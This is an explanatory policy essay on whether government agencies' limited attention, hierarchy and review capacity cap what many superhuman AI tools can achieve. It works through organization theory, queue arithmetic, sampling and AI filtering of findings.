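# Can Government Agencies Keep Up With Superhuman AI Tools? Attention, Hierarchy and Coordination as Limits

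## What the question is, and the organization theory it draws on

Governments mostly adopt artificial intelligence (AI) as separate tools, one for each kind of task. Officials still read the tools' output and have the legal power to act on it, and they work under superiors in agencies with separate budgets and mandates. One question for public administration is how far this human organization limits what the tools can achieve together. Most of the relevant ideas come from organization theory, the study of how people in groups divide work, pass on information and make decisions.

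A national government might have forty superhuman tools, AI systems that each outperform the best people at one kind of task and return outputs for people to use. The health ministry runs a tool that forecasts epidemics and another that designs vaccines. The tax authority has one that detects fraud, and the cyber agency has one that finds flaws in software. Each output is an item that someone may have to act on, such as a finding, a forecast, a target or a plan. The forty tools together are the government's portfolio. The government has a fixed number of officials who can read the outputs, judge them, combine the ones that belong together, and act, and that number doesn't grow when another tool adds more outputs. An epidemic forecast is useful to the vaccine designers, the border agency and the treasury, but each must spend time and effort turning it into something its own staff and tools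 can use (the interface cost). Some offices must also give formal agreement before anyone can act (a clearance).

In its yearly count of AI uses, the United States government listed 3,611 at 56 agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only 1,818 had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The list also includes chatbots and summarization services, so it doesn't measure how many superhuman tools agencies have. The legal scholar Caputo (2026) reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that 445 of the uses are labeled "high-impact". Caputo also notes that the government is cutting its expert workforce while it adopts AI, so the number of officials may not stay fixed.

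### Outputs, actions and results

Arguments about whether agencies can keep up tend to mix up three quantities: how much the tools produce, how much of that output officials act on, and the results in the world, such as infections prevented or taxes recovered.

Suppose the fraud tool flags 50,000 tax returns a year, all of them correctly, and investigators have time to open 4,000 cases. An upgrade doubles the flags to 100,000. Investigators still open only 4,000 cases, but results may improve considerably if they now pick the 4,000 largest frauds from the longer list. A cap on the number of outputs acted on therefore doesn't necessarily cap results. How much it limits results depends on how much the outputs vary in value and whether anyone can identify the valuable ones before doing the work.

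Researchers have long studied how information is lost between its production and its use. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that information held somewhere in an organization may be out of reach, unintelligible or too burdensome to use when a decision is made. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) makes the related point that information has value when it can change a choice that matters. By that test, a perfect forecast has no value for a budget if it reaches the treasury the day after that budget closes.

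Acting on an output is also different from checking it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), a theoretical paper on software teams that deploy AI-written code, separates the rate G at which decisions arrive for approval from the rate H at which a person can meaningfully verify them. H corresponds to an agency's review capacity, the number of outputs that the available people can properly check in a given time. When G exceeds H, people can keep approving decisions at the rate G while checking each one less and less. A person who signs without the time or means to check gives only nominal approval, but the agency's records will show the same signature as if they had checked.

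### Volume, speed and quality

Human organization can limit how many outputs officials deal with in a month, how quickly an output leads to action, or how good the decisions are. A remedy for one of these limits may not ease the others.

Caputo's example of the US air-quality standard for fine particles involves all three. The latest revision took three years to change one number. Staff had to process 700,000 comments, and the preamble ran to 200 pages. A tool that sorted the comments in an afternoon would handle the volume. How much it would shorten the three years depends on how long the scientific work, the legal steps and the clearances took, since it would speed up none of those. A faster procedure also wouldn't show that the agency had picked the right number.

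When work passes through offices in sequence, an agency can process more of it without finishing any single item sooner. If a proposal needs ten clearances of a week each, it takes ten weeks. Doubling the staff of every office may let twice as many proposals through, but each proposal still takes ten weeks if each clearance still takes a week. That delay may be tolerable for a plan to build hospitals, but a warning that an intruder is inside a government network is useless if it arrives ten weeks late.

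Quality is harder to see, because combining good outputs is a separate problem. Suppose twenty tools each propose one measure, which the government can adopt or reject. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible packages. Officials can consider each measure separately if the measures do not affect one another. But closing the border may cut off a vaccine plant's supplies, and then knowing the effect of each measure alone is not enough to identify the best package. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* makes the general point that accurate estimates can still be hard to combine when choices depend on one another. Another tool could search the million packages, but only after someone has specified what makes one package better than another.

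### Bounded rationality

The main reason to expect people to be the slow part is bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power, and so look for options that are good enough instead of the best. Simon, an American political scientist, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate in economics, called this satisficing. In a 1955 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes, he set out to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with a decision-maker who has only the information and computing capacity that real organisms have.

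Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes two ways to satisfice. Decision-makers can simplify the problem until they can find the exact best answer, or keep more of the real problem and accept a decent answer. An official facing forty tools has much the same choice, and can either ignore most of them and optimize over the rest or take rough account of them all.

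In the lecture, Simon applied the limit to machines as well as people, referring to "the limited computational powers of men and computers". Elsewhere, in a passage that Caputo quotes, he compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, with the task environment as one blade and the actor's computing ability as the other. Superhuman tools change both, adding computing power and presenting officials with a great many possible actions that nobody knew about before. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) draws the related inference that AI may relax some of Simon's constraints while leaving people to set the objectives and weigh the evidence, so deciding what deserves attention becomes relatively more important as analysis gets easier. The paper presents this as an extension of Simon's theory, not as his own finding. It also warns that expertise gives no general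 immunity to error, which matters whenever human review serves as the standard of safety.

Organizations help people work around bounded rationality. In Caputo's example, a scientist at the Environmental Protection Agency who models how particles spread does not need to understand the legal limits on the agency, because its lawyers do. But specialization divides knowledge among people, and the meetings, memos and reviews needed to combine it take time. Oversight also takes more effort as the amount of work grows and the work becomes more specialized, until some officials are so expert that their own managers cannot review the substance of their decisions. A superhuman tool is more expert at its task than anyone, so from the start no one can review the substance of its output.

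### Simon's argument about attention

In a 1971 talk, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", Simon applied this thinking to information systems. He argued that information consumes its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist include his example of neighbors who had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits. A world rich in rabbits, he said, soon becomes poor in lettuce. He added that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, as with a daily newspaper when the hours spent reading it are counted along with its price.

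*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces another of his examples, about a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the minister and the other readers could take in the larger volume of messages.

Simon derived a design rule from this. As *Information and Attention* quotes it, a new computer or office reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if "it absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces". A tool therefore brings relief only if it saves people more hours of attention than its outputs demand, and it can save hours only on information that people previously received. Suppose officials spend half an hour on each of 10,000 visa applications, or 5,000 hours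 in all. A tool that settles most of them and refers 300 to officials for an hour each frees 4,700 hours. The tool that finds software flaws may process millions of lines of code, but no official ever read that code, so it saves no hours. If it returns 300 flaws that take ten hours each to deal with, it adds 3,000 hours of work. It may still be the better purchase, since Simon's rule measures attention and not value.

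He concluded that a system meant to save attention must be "an information condenser", and that its designers should start by considering how much information it will keep away from other people. The system can store material that others would otherwise have to receive, or filter and transform it into something that takes less time to absorb. Condensing many outputs into a few always loses some detail. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), treat that loss as common to statistics, markets, bureaucracies and AI models, and ask what each discards and who gains or loses as a result.

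The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who responded to Simon at the same event, thought Simon valued leanness too much. Deutsch described attention as a series of operations in which a person has to recognize what matters, track it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from what happens. All this requires memory, and an organization also needs some duplication so that a message still gets through when one channel is blocked. The objection is a good one, because a summary shortens the reading but may do little for the later steps, which take up much of an agency's time.

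### How a hierarchy overloads

Simon's talk was about readers' limits. Three years later, the organization theorist Jay Galbraith worked out how the same limits affect a whole chain of command. The abstract of his *Organization Design* (1974) names Simon's theory of cognitive limits as "the guiding influence".

The account begins with a task too large for one office, such as a vaccination campaign that involves purchasing, transport and clinics. The offices that share the task depend on one another. If planners knew how many doses would arrive and where people would fall ill, they could settle everything in advance. Task uncertainty is the gap between the information the task requires and the information the organization already has. The wider the gap, the more decisions officials must make while the work is under way.

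An organization writes rules for situations that someone has foreseen. If clinics have a rule to discard any dose that has been too warm, a nurse can follow it without calling anyone. Staff refer exceptions, the cases that the rules don't cover, to a manager with authority over all the offices affected. This works while exceptions are rare, because each one has to wait for a manager's attention and a manager can direct only a limited number of people or systems (the span of control). When referrals multiply, headquarters sets a goal for each office, such as a number of doses per week within a budget, and lets the office choose how to meet it. The office then needs to refer a problem upward only when it has trouble meeting the goal.

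That also fails when there is enough uncertainty. Offices miss their targets faster than managers can revise them, referrals queue up, and decisions arrive after the situation has changed. The information load, which is the amount of information the organization must process to do its task, has outgrown its capacity to process it. Galbraith's four remedies were slack resources, self-contained units, better vertical information systems, and direct lateral links between departments.

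Superhuman tools can raise or lower the number of exceptions that reach managers. A better epidemic forecast reduces uncertainty, so fewer exceptions arise, while a tool whose findings fit no existing rule creates more. Suppose an office handles 20,000 items a month, its rules settle 98% of them, and the other 400 go to managers who can deal with 500. If new tools triple the items to 60,000 and the rules stay the same, 1,200 go to managers. To bring that down to 500, the rules would have to settle about 99.2% of items, cutting unsettled cases from 20 per thousand to about 8. That could be easy for visa applications and very hard for intelligence warnings. Galbraith's theory explains why overload happens but doesn't quantify the point at which a given ministry reaches it.

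### What a bureaucracy is for

Hierarchy helps a government hold officials accountable as well as process information, so a government has reason to keep it even if machines process information better. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's description of bureaucracy as an arrangement of divided work, impersonal rules, written records and ranked authority. Together these features let outsiders trace a decision to a responsible official, and through that official's superiors to elected representatives. This kind of accountability depends on people who respond to penalties, such as losing a promotion, a job or, in the worst case, their liberty. Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI should serve as a tool within these human lines of responsibility.

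They give bureaucracy two aims: to carry out legislation faithfully, and to keep the state stable over the long term, which they call stewardship. These aims can conflict. Some of the slowness people dislike in a civil service also keeps policy steady between elections and counteracts governments that change policy too sharply. A reform that doubles the number of outputs an agency acts on may weaken that protection, so higher throughput is not always better.

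People outside the agency also need to understand its decisions. Caputo points out that judges, legislators and citizens also have limited time and expertise, and that courts have largely responded by reviewing an agency's procedure and records, because they cannot judge its science. An agency that solved its own attention problem would still have to explain its decisions to a judge with a small staff.

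### Four views

There are four competing views of how much all this limits a portfolio of superhuman tools. The first is that human review is a hard limit, so a government can gain from its tools only as much as its officials have time to read, judge and decide on. The second is that agencies can raise this limit by delegating, reorganizing, and using AI itself to sort and condense what reaches their officials. The third is that the limit comes from incentives rather than attention, because agencies have conflicting goals and officials often have reasons to ignore, distort or block what a tool finds. The fourth is that officials under enough pressure will keep signing but stop checking, which removes the limit but weakens human control.

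## First view: human review caps what the tools can achieve

The simplest argument that people are the binding limit comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that processors can share, so the rest soon determines how long the job takes. The same arithmetic applies to a government agency. Suppose officials must still do a share H of the original work at their old pace, while tools do the rest k times faster. The overall speed-up is then 1 / (H + (1 − H)/k), which approaches but never exceeds 1/H as k grows.

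Suppose a permit for a chemical plant takes 100 days, and officials spend 20 of them reading, deciding and signing, so H is 20%. Tools that work 100 times faster finish the other 80 days' work in 0.8 days. The permit now takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. The limit is 5 times faster, because the officials still need their 20 days. Tools that work 1,000 times faster would save less than one more day. If the tools that are 100 times faster also did half of the officials' work, the permit would take 10.9 days. Once the tools are fast, almost all the remaining gain must come from shrinking the human share.

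Human review can limit what the tools achieve and still leave room for large gains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). It remarks that even if AI automates 99% of execution, the last 1% of essential human oversight is still a bottleneck. But by Amdahl's formula, an H of 1% allows a hundredfold speed-up, which would satisfy most agencies. The first view therefore depends on H being large or growing, not just on some human work remaining.

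Amdahl's formula also assumes a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers take on bigger jobs. A planning tool might compare a thousand sites for the chemical plant where engineers used to compare three, and officials would still decide on one permit. The result would improve without adding human work. But if people must read and decide on every extra output separately, the human work grows along with the machine work, and the formula overstates the gain.

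### A queue that never clears

A hypothetical agency has 40 tools that each return 50 findings a day, or 2,000 in all. It employs 100 reviewers with six usable hours a day, and a proper check takes 30 minutes. Each reviewer clears 12 findings a day, or 1,200 across the team, so the backlog grows by 800 a day. After a working year of 250 days, 200,000 findings are waiting. If reviewers take them in order of arrival, a new finding waits 167 working days, or about eight months, before anyone opens it.

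Now suppose the agency upgrades its tools, and each one returns 100 findings a day of the same average quality. Reviewers still clear 1,200 a day, so the agency acts on no more findings than before. The backlog grows by 2,800 a day instead of 800, and the share of findings that anyone checks falls from 60% to 30%.

An upgrade that made the findings more accurate would do more good than one that produced more of them. If half of the findings are correct, 1,200 checks yield 600 worth acting on. If three quarters are correct, they yield 900. Extra findings help only where someone can pick out the valuable ones before checking them, as with the largest tax frauds. The first view is therefore strongest where nobody can tell what a finding is worth without the half-hour check.

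To keep up with the original 2,000 findings, the agency would need 167 reviewers, and even they would have no spare hours for a busy day. Alternatively, the existing 100 could spend 18 minutes on each finding. This would avoid the expense of hiring, but evidence from patent offices suggests that the quality of review would fall. Frakes and Wasserman found in 2017 that when promotion left patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less often valid. If time per item keeps shrinking, reviewers will eventually approve items without really reviewing them.

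The half-hour figure also holds only if a reviewer can judge each finding alone. When measures affect one another, as the border closure and the vaccine plant do, someone also has to compare them. Forty tools make 780 pairs, and the work of comparing them grows faster than the number of findings.

### Load that compounds and staff that do not

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives a general condition for this kind of overload. People can review everything in substance only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. For the invented agency, V × L is 1,000 hours a day and C is 600.

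Naito's main result is that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and the agency adds a fixed number of reviewers each year, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the head start. If the agency doubles its staff to 200 reviewers, it has 1,200 hours a day against a load of 1,000, but with the load growing by 30% a year, the spare capacity lasts only about eight months. More generally, at 30% growth and with no further hiring, doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, since halving it to 15% nearly doubles whatever time the agency has left. Hiring keeps up only if the workforce grows by the same percentage as the load.

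Naito doubts that more accurate tools would remove the limit set by human review, even though accurate work needs less checking. Naito divides the reviewer's time into three parts. Reviewers first identify the kind of statement, such as a fact, an inference or an opinion, because each needs a different test. Then they judge it. Then the institution responds, by drafting a reasoned refusal, revising a treatment plan or patching the software. Greater accuracy tends to shorten the judging, though Naito thinks much of that saving comes from people checking less carefully when errors are rare. It also leads the institution to accept more outputs, which adds to the response work.

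Suppose each correct finding in the invented agency takes two hours to act on. When accuracy rises from half to three quarters, correct findings rise from 600 to 900 a day, and the response work rises from 1,200 hours to 1,800, three times the reviewers' total hours. Software maintainers faced the same problem during the 2026 flood of AI-found flaws, because they still had to make a repair for each correct report.

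Naito also gives an example in which the public ends up worse off despite better screening. If AI-assisted development triples the number of applications to a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. With 1,000 applications and an error rate of 2%, the agency approves 20 harmful products. With 3,000 applications and a rate of 1%, it approves 30. This counts only the harm, though, and the agency also approves about three times as many good products. Naito holds that in fields where errors do great harm, people decide what to tolerate by the absolute number of failures. That seems fair for nuclear licenses and less so for medicines, where people also die waiting for a cure to be approved.

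Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits it to fields where errors do severe harm, no mechanical check exists, a person or organization answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit. Patent offices meet these conditions. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A government's own tools don't meet the last condition, because officials can tell a tool to return fewer findings. That would stop the backlog from growing, but it wouldn't increase the number of findings used, so it doesn't refute the first view.

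### Cheap to do, expensive to check

Naito takes the time per item as given. Catalini and colleagues try to explain why checking stays expensive while everything else gets cheap. They compare two costs for every task in an economy.

The cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Both grow, so the cost falls for every task at once. The cost to verify a result is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, divided by the expert's experience. An engineer learns within minutes whether a software patch works, but it takes decades to learn whether a pension reform did. Catalini and colleagues count that whole period as a cost, even if the expert's review takes an afternoon, because someone is answerable for an undetected error throughout. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced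 expert can foresee some results without waiting for them.

A task is worth automating when automating it costs less than the human wage, and worth checking when checking it costs less than the verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to have it checked. These two tests sort tasks into four groups, shown here with examples from government.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
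|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone": a software flaw that an engineer can reproduce | "Runaway risk zone": a forecast of a pension reform's effects in thirty years |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan zone": repairs to an old bridge | "Pure tacit zone": a judgment about whether a rival leader will keep a private promise |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that machines can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. As computing power grows, the first share approaches 100%. The second depends on human experience, and Catalini and colleagues argue that automation reduces this experience because people become experts by doing routine work as juniors. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles in proportion to the hours people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If machines take half the routine work and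 no practice replaces it, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. If that cost were all reviewer time, the invented agency's 100 reviewers would clear 600 findings a day instead of 1,200. As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

These are the strongest grounds for thinking that the cap might tighten over time, but they come from a model, not from measurements of any agency. Catalini and colleagues call the model's core "reduced-form", meaning that it leaves out much of the underlying detail, and they draw its paths with illustrative values. The model shows which direction each force pushes, but a minister can't use it to work out how wide the gap is or when it will matter.

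The conclusion that verification limits growth follows partly from the model's assumption that unverifiable work is worthless. In its production equation, machine labor adds to output only to the extent that people can affordably verify it, and the rest is excluded even if it is correct. That may be sensible for a bridge design, since nobody should build from drawings that no one can vouch for, but it is plainly too strict for a translation of a tourist leaflet.

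Retellings also state the claim more strongly than the research does. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, the time a person needs to check AI's work is "fixed by biology". Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, describes a cap on how fully the economy can realize AI's benefits. In the model itself, however, the cost of checking isn't fixed. Simulated practice builds experience, monitoring tools reveal errors sooner, and legal liability raises the budget for checks. Human hours are limited, but the amount of checking people get done in an hour can change.

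### Pearl Harbor and the crowded agenda

Long before AI, governments had more information than they could use. In *Pearl Harbor*, the military analyst Wohlstetter (1962) studied why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, which was reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her thesis as that officials did not see the signals amid the noise. The clues that look obvious in hindsight reached Washington mixed with many others that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. They were also spread across several agencies, and secrecy and bureaucracy slowed the sharing of information.

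On this reading, forty superhuman tools could make a surprise more likely by burying the one important finding under thousands of correct but unimportant ones. But the book's foreword gives a different explanation, "a poverty of expectations". Officials had already decided which dangers were likely, and an air raid on Hawaii was not among them. More reviewers with the same expectations might have read every message and still missed the danger. A tool that estimated the probability of a raid might have helped more than any number of extra reviewers, if someone had believed the estimate.

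Even a careful analyst has to decide when to pass a warning to a leader. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor with a formal model, treats this as a choice between alerting the leader now and waiting until more is known. An early alert may waste the leader's time, while a late one may leave no time to act. Better tools can improve the analyst's probability estimates, but they don't increase the time the leader has to consider warnings.

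The political scientist Betts went further in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), which argues that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, and much less on analysts who overlooked relevant data. Leaders often heard a correct estimate and dismissed it. He found that the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or having several advisers argue opposing cases, either required more time than leaders have or created new problems.

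Betts's argument supports the first view only in part. Leaders' time does limit the remedies, so attention at the top is scarce, as the view requires. But a leader who hears a correct warning and rejects it has not run out of review capacity. If failures usually happen this way, condensing the information perfectly and getting it to the right leader would not help.

The best evidence about attention in government as a whole comes from *The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner. In their account, many agencies and committees work on different issues in parallel, but the few people at the top take up issues more or less one at a time. Most issues therefore get no attention from the top in most years, and when one does, the response is often abrupt. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in decades of US federal budgets. Compared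 with a bell curve, more of the yearly changes in spending were tiny or huge, and fewer were in between.

The invented agency therefore has a harder problem than its queue suggests, because it can hire more reviewers but the country can't add a second cabinet. A cabinet that takes five decisions a week for 50 weeks takes 250 a year. The agency's tools return 500,000 findings a year. If only one in a thousand needs a cabinet decision, that makes 500, twice what the cabinet can handle, from one agency alone. Jones and Baumgartner attribute only part of the pattern to scarce attention. Rules and veto points also hold back change until pressure builds, and they would remain even if ministers could read much faster.

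### Does every output need its own review?

The agency's backlog grows because every finding takes half an hour of somebody's day. Drop that assumption and the numbers change quickly.

Some outputs are easy to check. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of protein structures and mathematical proofs, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine found it. People can also confirm a software flaw if the tool demonstrates it by making the program fail. Naito excludes such fields from the argument. Officials can also approve a rule once and use it to settle thousands of cases, as they already do with tax returns.

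For other outputs, a sample may be enough. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen findings and all are correct, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the findings are wrong. (If 1% were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.) The agency needs roughly 300 checks whether there are 2,000 findings or 200,000, so the review work no longer grows with the number of findings. Catalini and colleagues themselves call sampling inevitable once deployment outruns the supply of experts.

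Sampling has limits. It controls the average error but not the worst one, so it suits parking fines better than air strikes. It works only if reviewers can recognize errors, and how well people check AI is a separate question. The correct answer must also be known at the time of review, so a reviewer who samples 300 thirty-year pension forecasts will learn very little. And some decisions, such as whether to detain a particular person, call for an official who has looked at that case and is accountable for the decision.

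Handing the checks to another AI system would remove the queue. But Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will miss the same mistakes, so recorded verification rises while reliability falls. They represent this as a penalty, which they assume is large. Its actual size depends on how different the two systems are, which people can test.

Let r be the share of outputs that need individual human review. Reviewers who can do 1,200 checks a day can support 1,200/r outputs a day, a ceiling with the same form as Amdahl's 1/H. If r is 100%, the agency can handle 1,200 findings a day. At 60%, it can handle all 2,000, and the backlog stops growing. If reviewers also set aside 300 checks a day to sample the other outputs, r must fall to 45% for the agency to keep up. At 1%, the remaining 900 checks would support 90,000 findings a day, and the agency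 would run out of people to carry out the decisions long before review became the limit.

The first view is right about any agency that insists on reading everything. Elsewhere, how far it holds depends on r, the share of outputs that people review. Each time the tools double their output, r has to halve for the same staff to keep up. That is plausible for visa applications, where a longer record of past cases lets officials leave more of the routine ones to a rule. It is much less plausible for military targets or emergency powers, where the reasons for individual review have little to do with how often the tool is right. Someone also has to decide which outputs go without review, and if that person wrongly exempts a dangerous finding, a reviewer will see it only if it happens to be sampled for checking.

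## Second view: better organization and AI assistance can raise the cap

In one field trial, a tax department used a fraud-detection model that flagged sham firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking the flags and acting on them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite the case to explain why capable AI can be slow to make a difference. More hours of review would have done little to help, but the government could have written the procedure that the department needed.

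People who hold the second view think that much of the human limit comes from deadlines, reporting lines and divisions of authority that governments chose before they had AI tools and can change. *Government is a messy job* (Monge, 2026) describes governments as essentially information-processing machines, which makes them especially open to change by AI, though it adds that their work is also deeply political.

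### Galbraith's remedies and what they cost

Galbraith's four remedies for an overloaded hierarchy either reduce the information that has to be passed along (slack and self-contained units) or increase the amount that an organization can handle (vertical information systems and lateral links).

Slack means accepting a lower standard of performance, such as a later deadline, a larger stock or a less ambitious target, so that fewer exceptions need a decision. A health ministry with three months of vaccine in store doesn't have to react to every change in the epidemic forecast, but it pays for storage and throws away doses that expire. Later deadlines help only when the load is uneven. The invented agency's reviewers can clear 1,200 findings a day. If its tools returned 1,000 on most days and 1,600 on a bad day, the reviewers would clear the extra 400 over the next two days. At a steady 2,000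 a day they would never catch up, so the agency would have to lower its target and leave some findings unreviewed. Galbraith warned that an organization that chooses none of the remedies gets slack anyway, by missing its deadlines and overspending its budgets.

Some of the load on agencies comes from public requests, which governments can discourage. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 possible cases of AI causing surges in requests to public services across 11 jurisdictions. Based on precedent, they expect government responses to stop most such surges. But the quickest measures to introduce, such as fees, often make access less equal.

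One remedy is to create self-contained units, each with a tool and everything it needs to act on the tool's outputs. If the cyber agency had the authority to repair any government system in which its tool found a flaw, it wouldn't need clearance from the ministry that runs the system. If each clearance takes a week, a repair that now needs clearance from four offices would happen four weeks sooner. But the government would pay for some of the same expertise several times, because each unit needs its own lawyers and engineers. Units also overlook effects outside their own area. A cyber team that takes a server offline may not know that the treasury is using it to pay pensions.

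*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models when local control is worth having. A headquarters and two local managers put effort into a joint business, and each has a stronger reason to invest effort when they control an asset. Directing the assets together multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, and the manager could get a fraction α of that return without headquarters. Central control is certain to produce more than local control if λ > 1 + 3α. This means λ must exceed 1.6 to guarantee the result when managers can get a fifth of the return alone, and 3.4 when they can get four fifths.

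The condition applies only if local knowledge can be transferred. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of it can't be, and in that case local control is always better in the model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes more of this knowledge transferable, for instance by learning from records of how experts work, and that it also lets headquarters process more of it. Both changes strengthen the case for central control. A ministry can't apply the threshold directly, since the parties in the model bargain over shares of what they produce and officials don't. But the model can still help a ministry decide which tools to leave with self-contained units. Central direction would add little to a tool that schedules road repairs, because the tool affects few other offices and λ is therefore close to 1. It could add more to an epidemic forecast, which affects many offices.

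Better vertical information systems bring more information, sooner or in a more usable form, to people with wider authority. They also need fewer connections. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that n offices need only n links to a central hub, compared with n(n − 1) if each deals directly with every other and each direction counts separately. For forty tools, that is 40 links instead of 1,560. But the government has to build and maintain the system, and the system has to condense information because it delivers more of it to the top of the hierarchy, where attention is scarcest.

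Lateral links let offices at the same level settle a matter without referring it to their superiors. The epidemic forecasters might lend a liaison officer to the vaccine designers, or the two offices might form a joint team. These links take staff time. If all 780 pairs of tool teams held a monthly one-hour meeting with one person from each team, the meetings would take 1,560 staff hours a month, about an eighth of the working time of the agency's 100 reviewers. Most pairs have nothing to discuss, so a government would link only those that do. It would then miss useful connections that nobody expected, and any dispute that the two offices couldn't settle would still go to their superiors.

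### Condensing by machine

Monge reports that in March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the civil service that "no person's substantive time" should go on a task that AI can do better, faster and to the same standard. Sorting findings is an obvious candidate for handing to AI.

An AI system can remove duplicates, as when three tools find the same flaw in the same program. It can rank the remaining findings and merge related ones, so that forty reports of fever from neighboring clinics become one report of an outbreak. It can also report only the findings that differ from what was expected. When a finding can be tested automatically, the system can check whether it is correct instead of estimating.

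Each of these operations loses different information. Combining duplicate results into one entry hides how many tools reached the result independently, unless the system shows the count, and agreement among three tools is better evidence than one tool's result. A merged report may hide a disagreement between tools. Ranking loses information only when reviewers run out of time before reaching the lowest-ranked items. Exception reporting depends on someone's idea of what is normal, and before Pearl Harbor that idea didn't account for an air raid on Hawaii.

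To see how much condensing can help, suppose 20 of the invented agency's 2,000 daily findings are crucial, and reviewers recognize a crucial finding whenever they open one. If they open 1,200 at random, they see 60% of the findings, so on average they catch 12 crucial ones and miss 8. If the agency installs a filter that passes on 600 findings and loses 5% of the crucial ones, reviewers can open all 600 and catch 19 crucial findings, so they miss 1 a day instead of 8 with half as many checks.

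Even a much worse filter would be an improvement, as long as it lost fewer than 40% of the crucial findings. Reviewers who opened the 600 it passed would then catch more of them than reviewers who opened 1,200 at random.

The filter also makes upgrades to the tools worth more. If the tools doubled their output to 4,000 findings, 40 of them crucial, reviewers choosing at random would still catch only 12. A filter that passed 30% of the findings and again lost 5% of the crucial ones would give reviewers 1,200 findings to open, including 38 of the 40. The filter would raise the cap by letting the same staff catch about three times as many crucial findings.

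### How a good filter can fail

A filter's average loss rate doesn't show which findings it loses. If a filter loses 5% of crucial findings at random, and three findings point to the same danger, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But another filter with the same 5% rate might keep every crucial finding except one kind, such as those about attacks through a device missing from its training data. It would lose every finding about such an attack, however many there were.

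In their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Farrell and Shalizi give a reason to expect errors to cluster like this. Training a statistical model to perform well on average makes it better in common situations but worse in rare ones, and it may give no sign that a situation is rare. Some of the most important warnings concern events that have hardly ever happened. Bullock and colleagues also warn that an AI system shared by many agencies could make harmful decisions at scale. If forty offices build their filters on the same model, the filters may all miss the same finding.

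An adversary can create a cluster on purpose. Suppose 5 of the 20 crucial findings each day concern a smuggling ring that has learned what the filter ignores. The filter then misses all 5, plus 5% of the other 15, for a total of 5.75 a day, and loses most of its advantage over random review. Officials can be adversaries too. Farrell and Shalizi expect junior officials to try to influence the documents that the AI reads if their seniors judge them by AI-written reports.

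Nobody can learn to avoid a random check, however, and the filter leaves reviewers with 600 spare checks a day. If they use these on a random selection of the 1,400 rejected findings, they recover 43% of what the filter lost. Daily misses fall from 5.75 to about 3.3 with the smuggling ring, and from 1 to about 0.6 without it.

On average, this combination beats 1,200 random checks whenever the filter is any better than chance. A filter that picked its 600 findings at random would reject 14 of the 20 crucial ones. Random checks on the rejects would recover 6 of those, leaving the same 8 misses as before. The agency risks little by installing a mediocre filter as long as it keeps using the hours saved to check what the filter rejects, but it loses this protection if it cuts the staff instead.

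### From sorting findings to running the hierarchy

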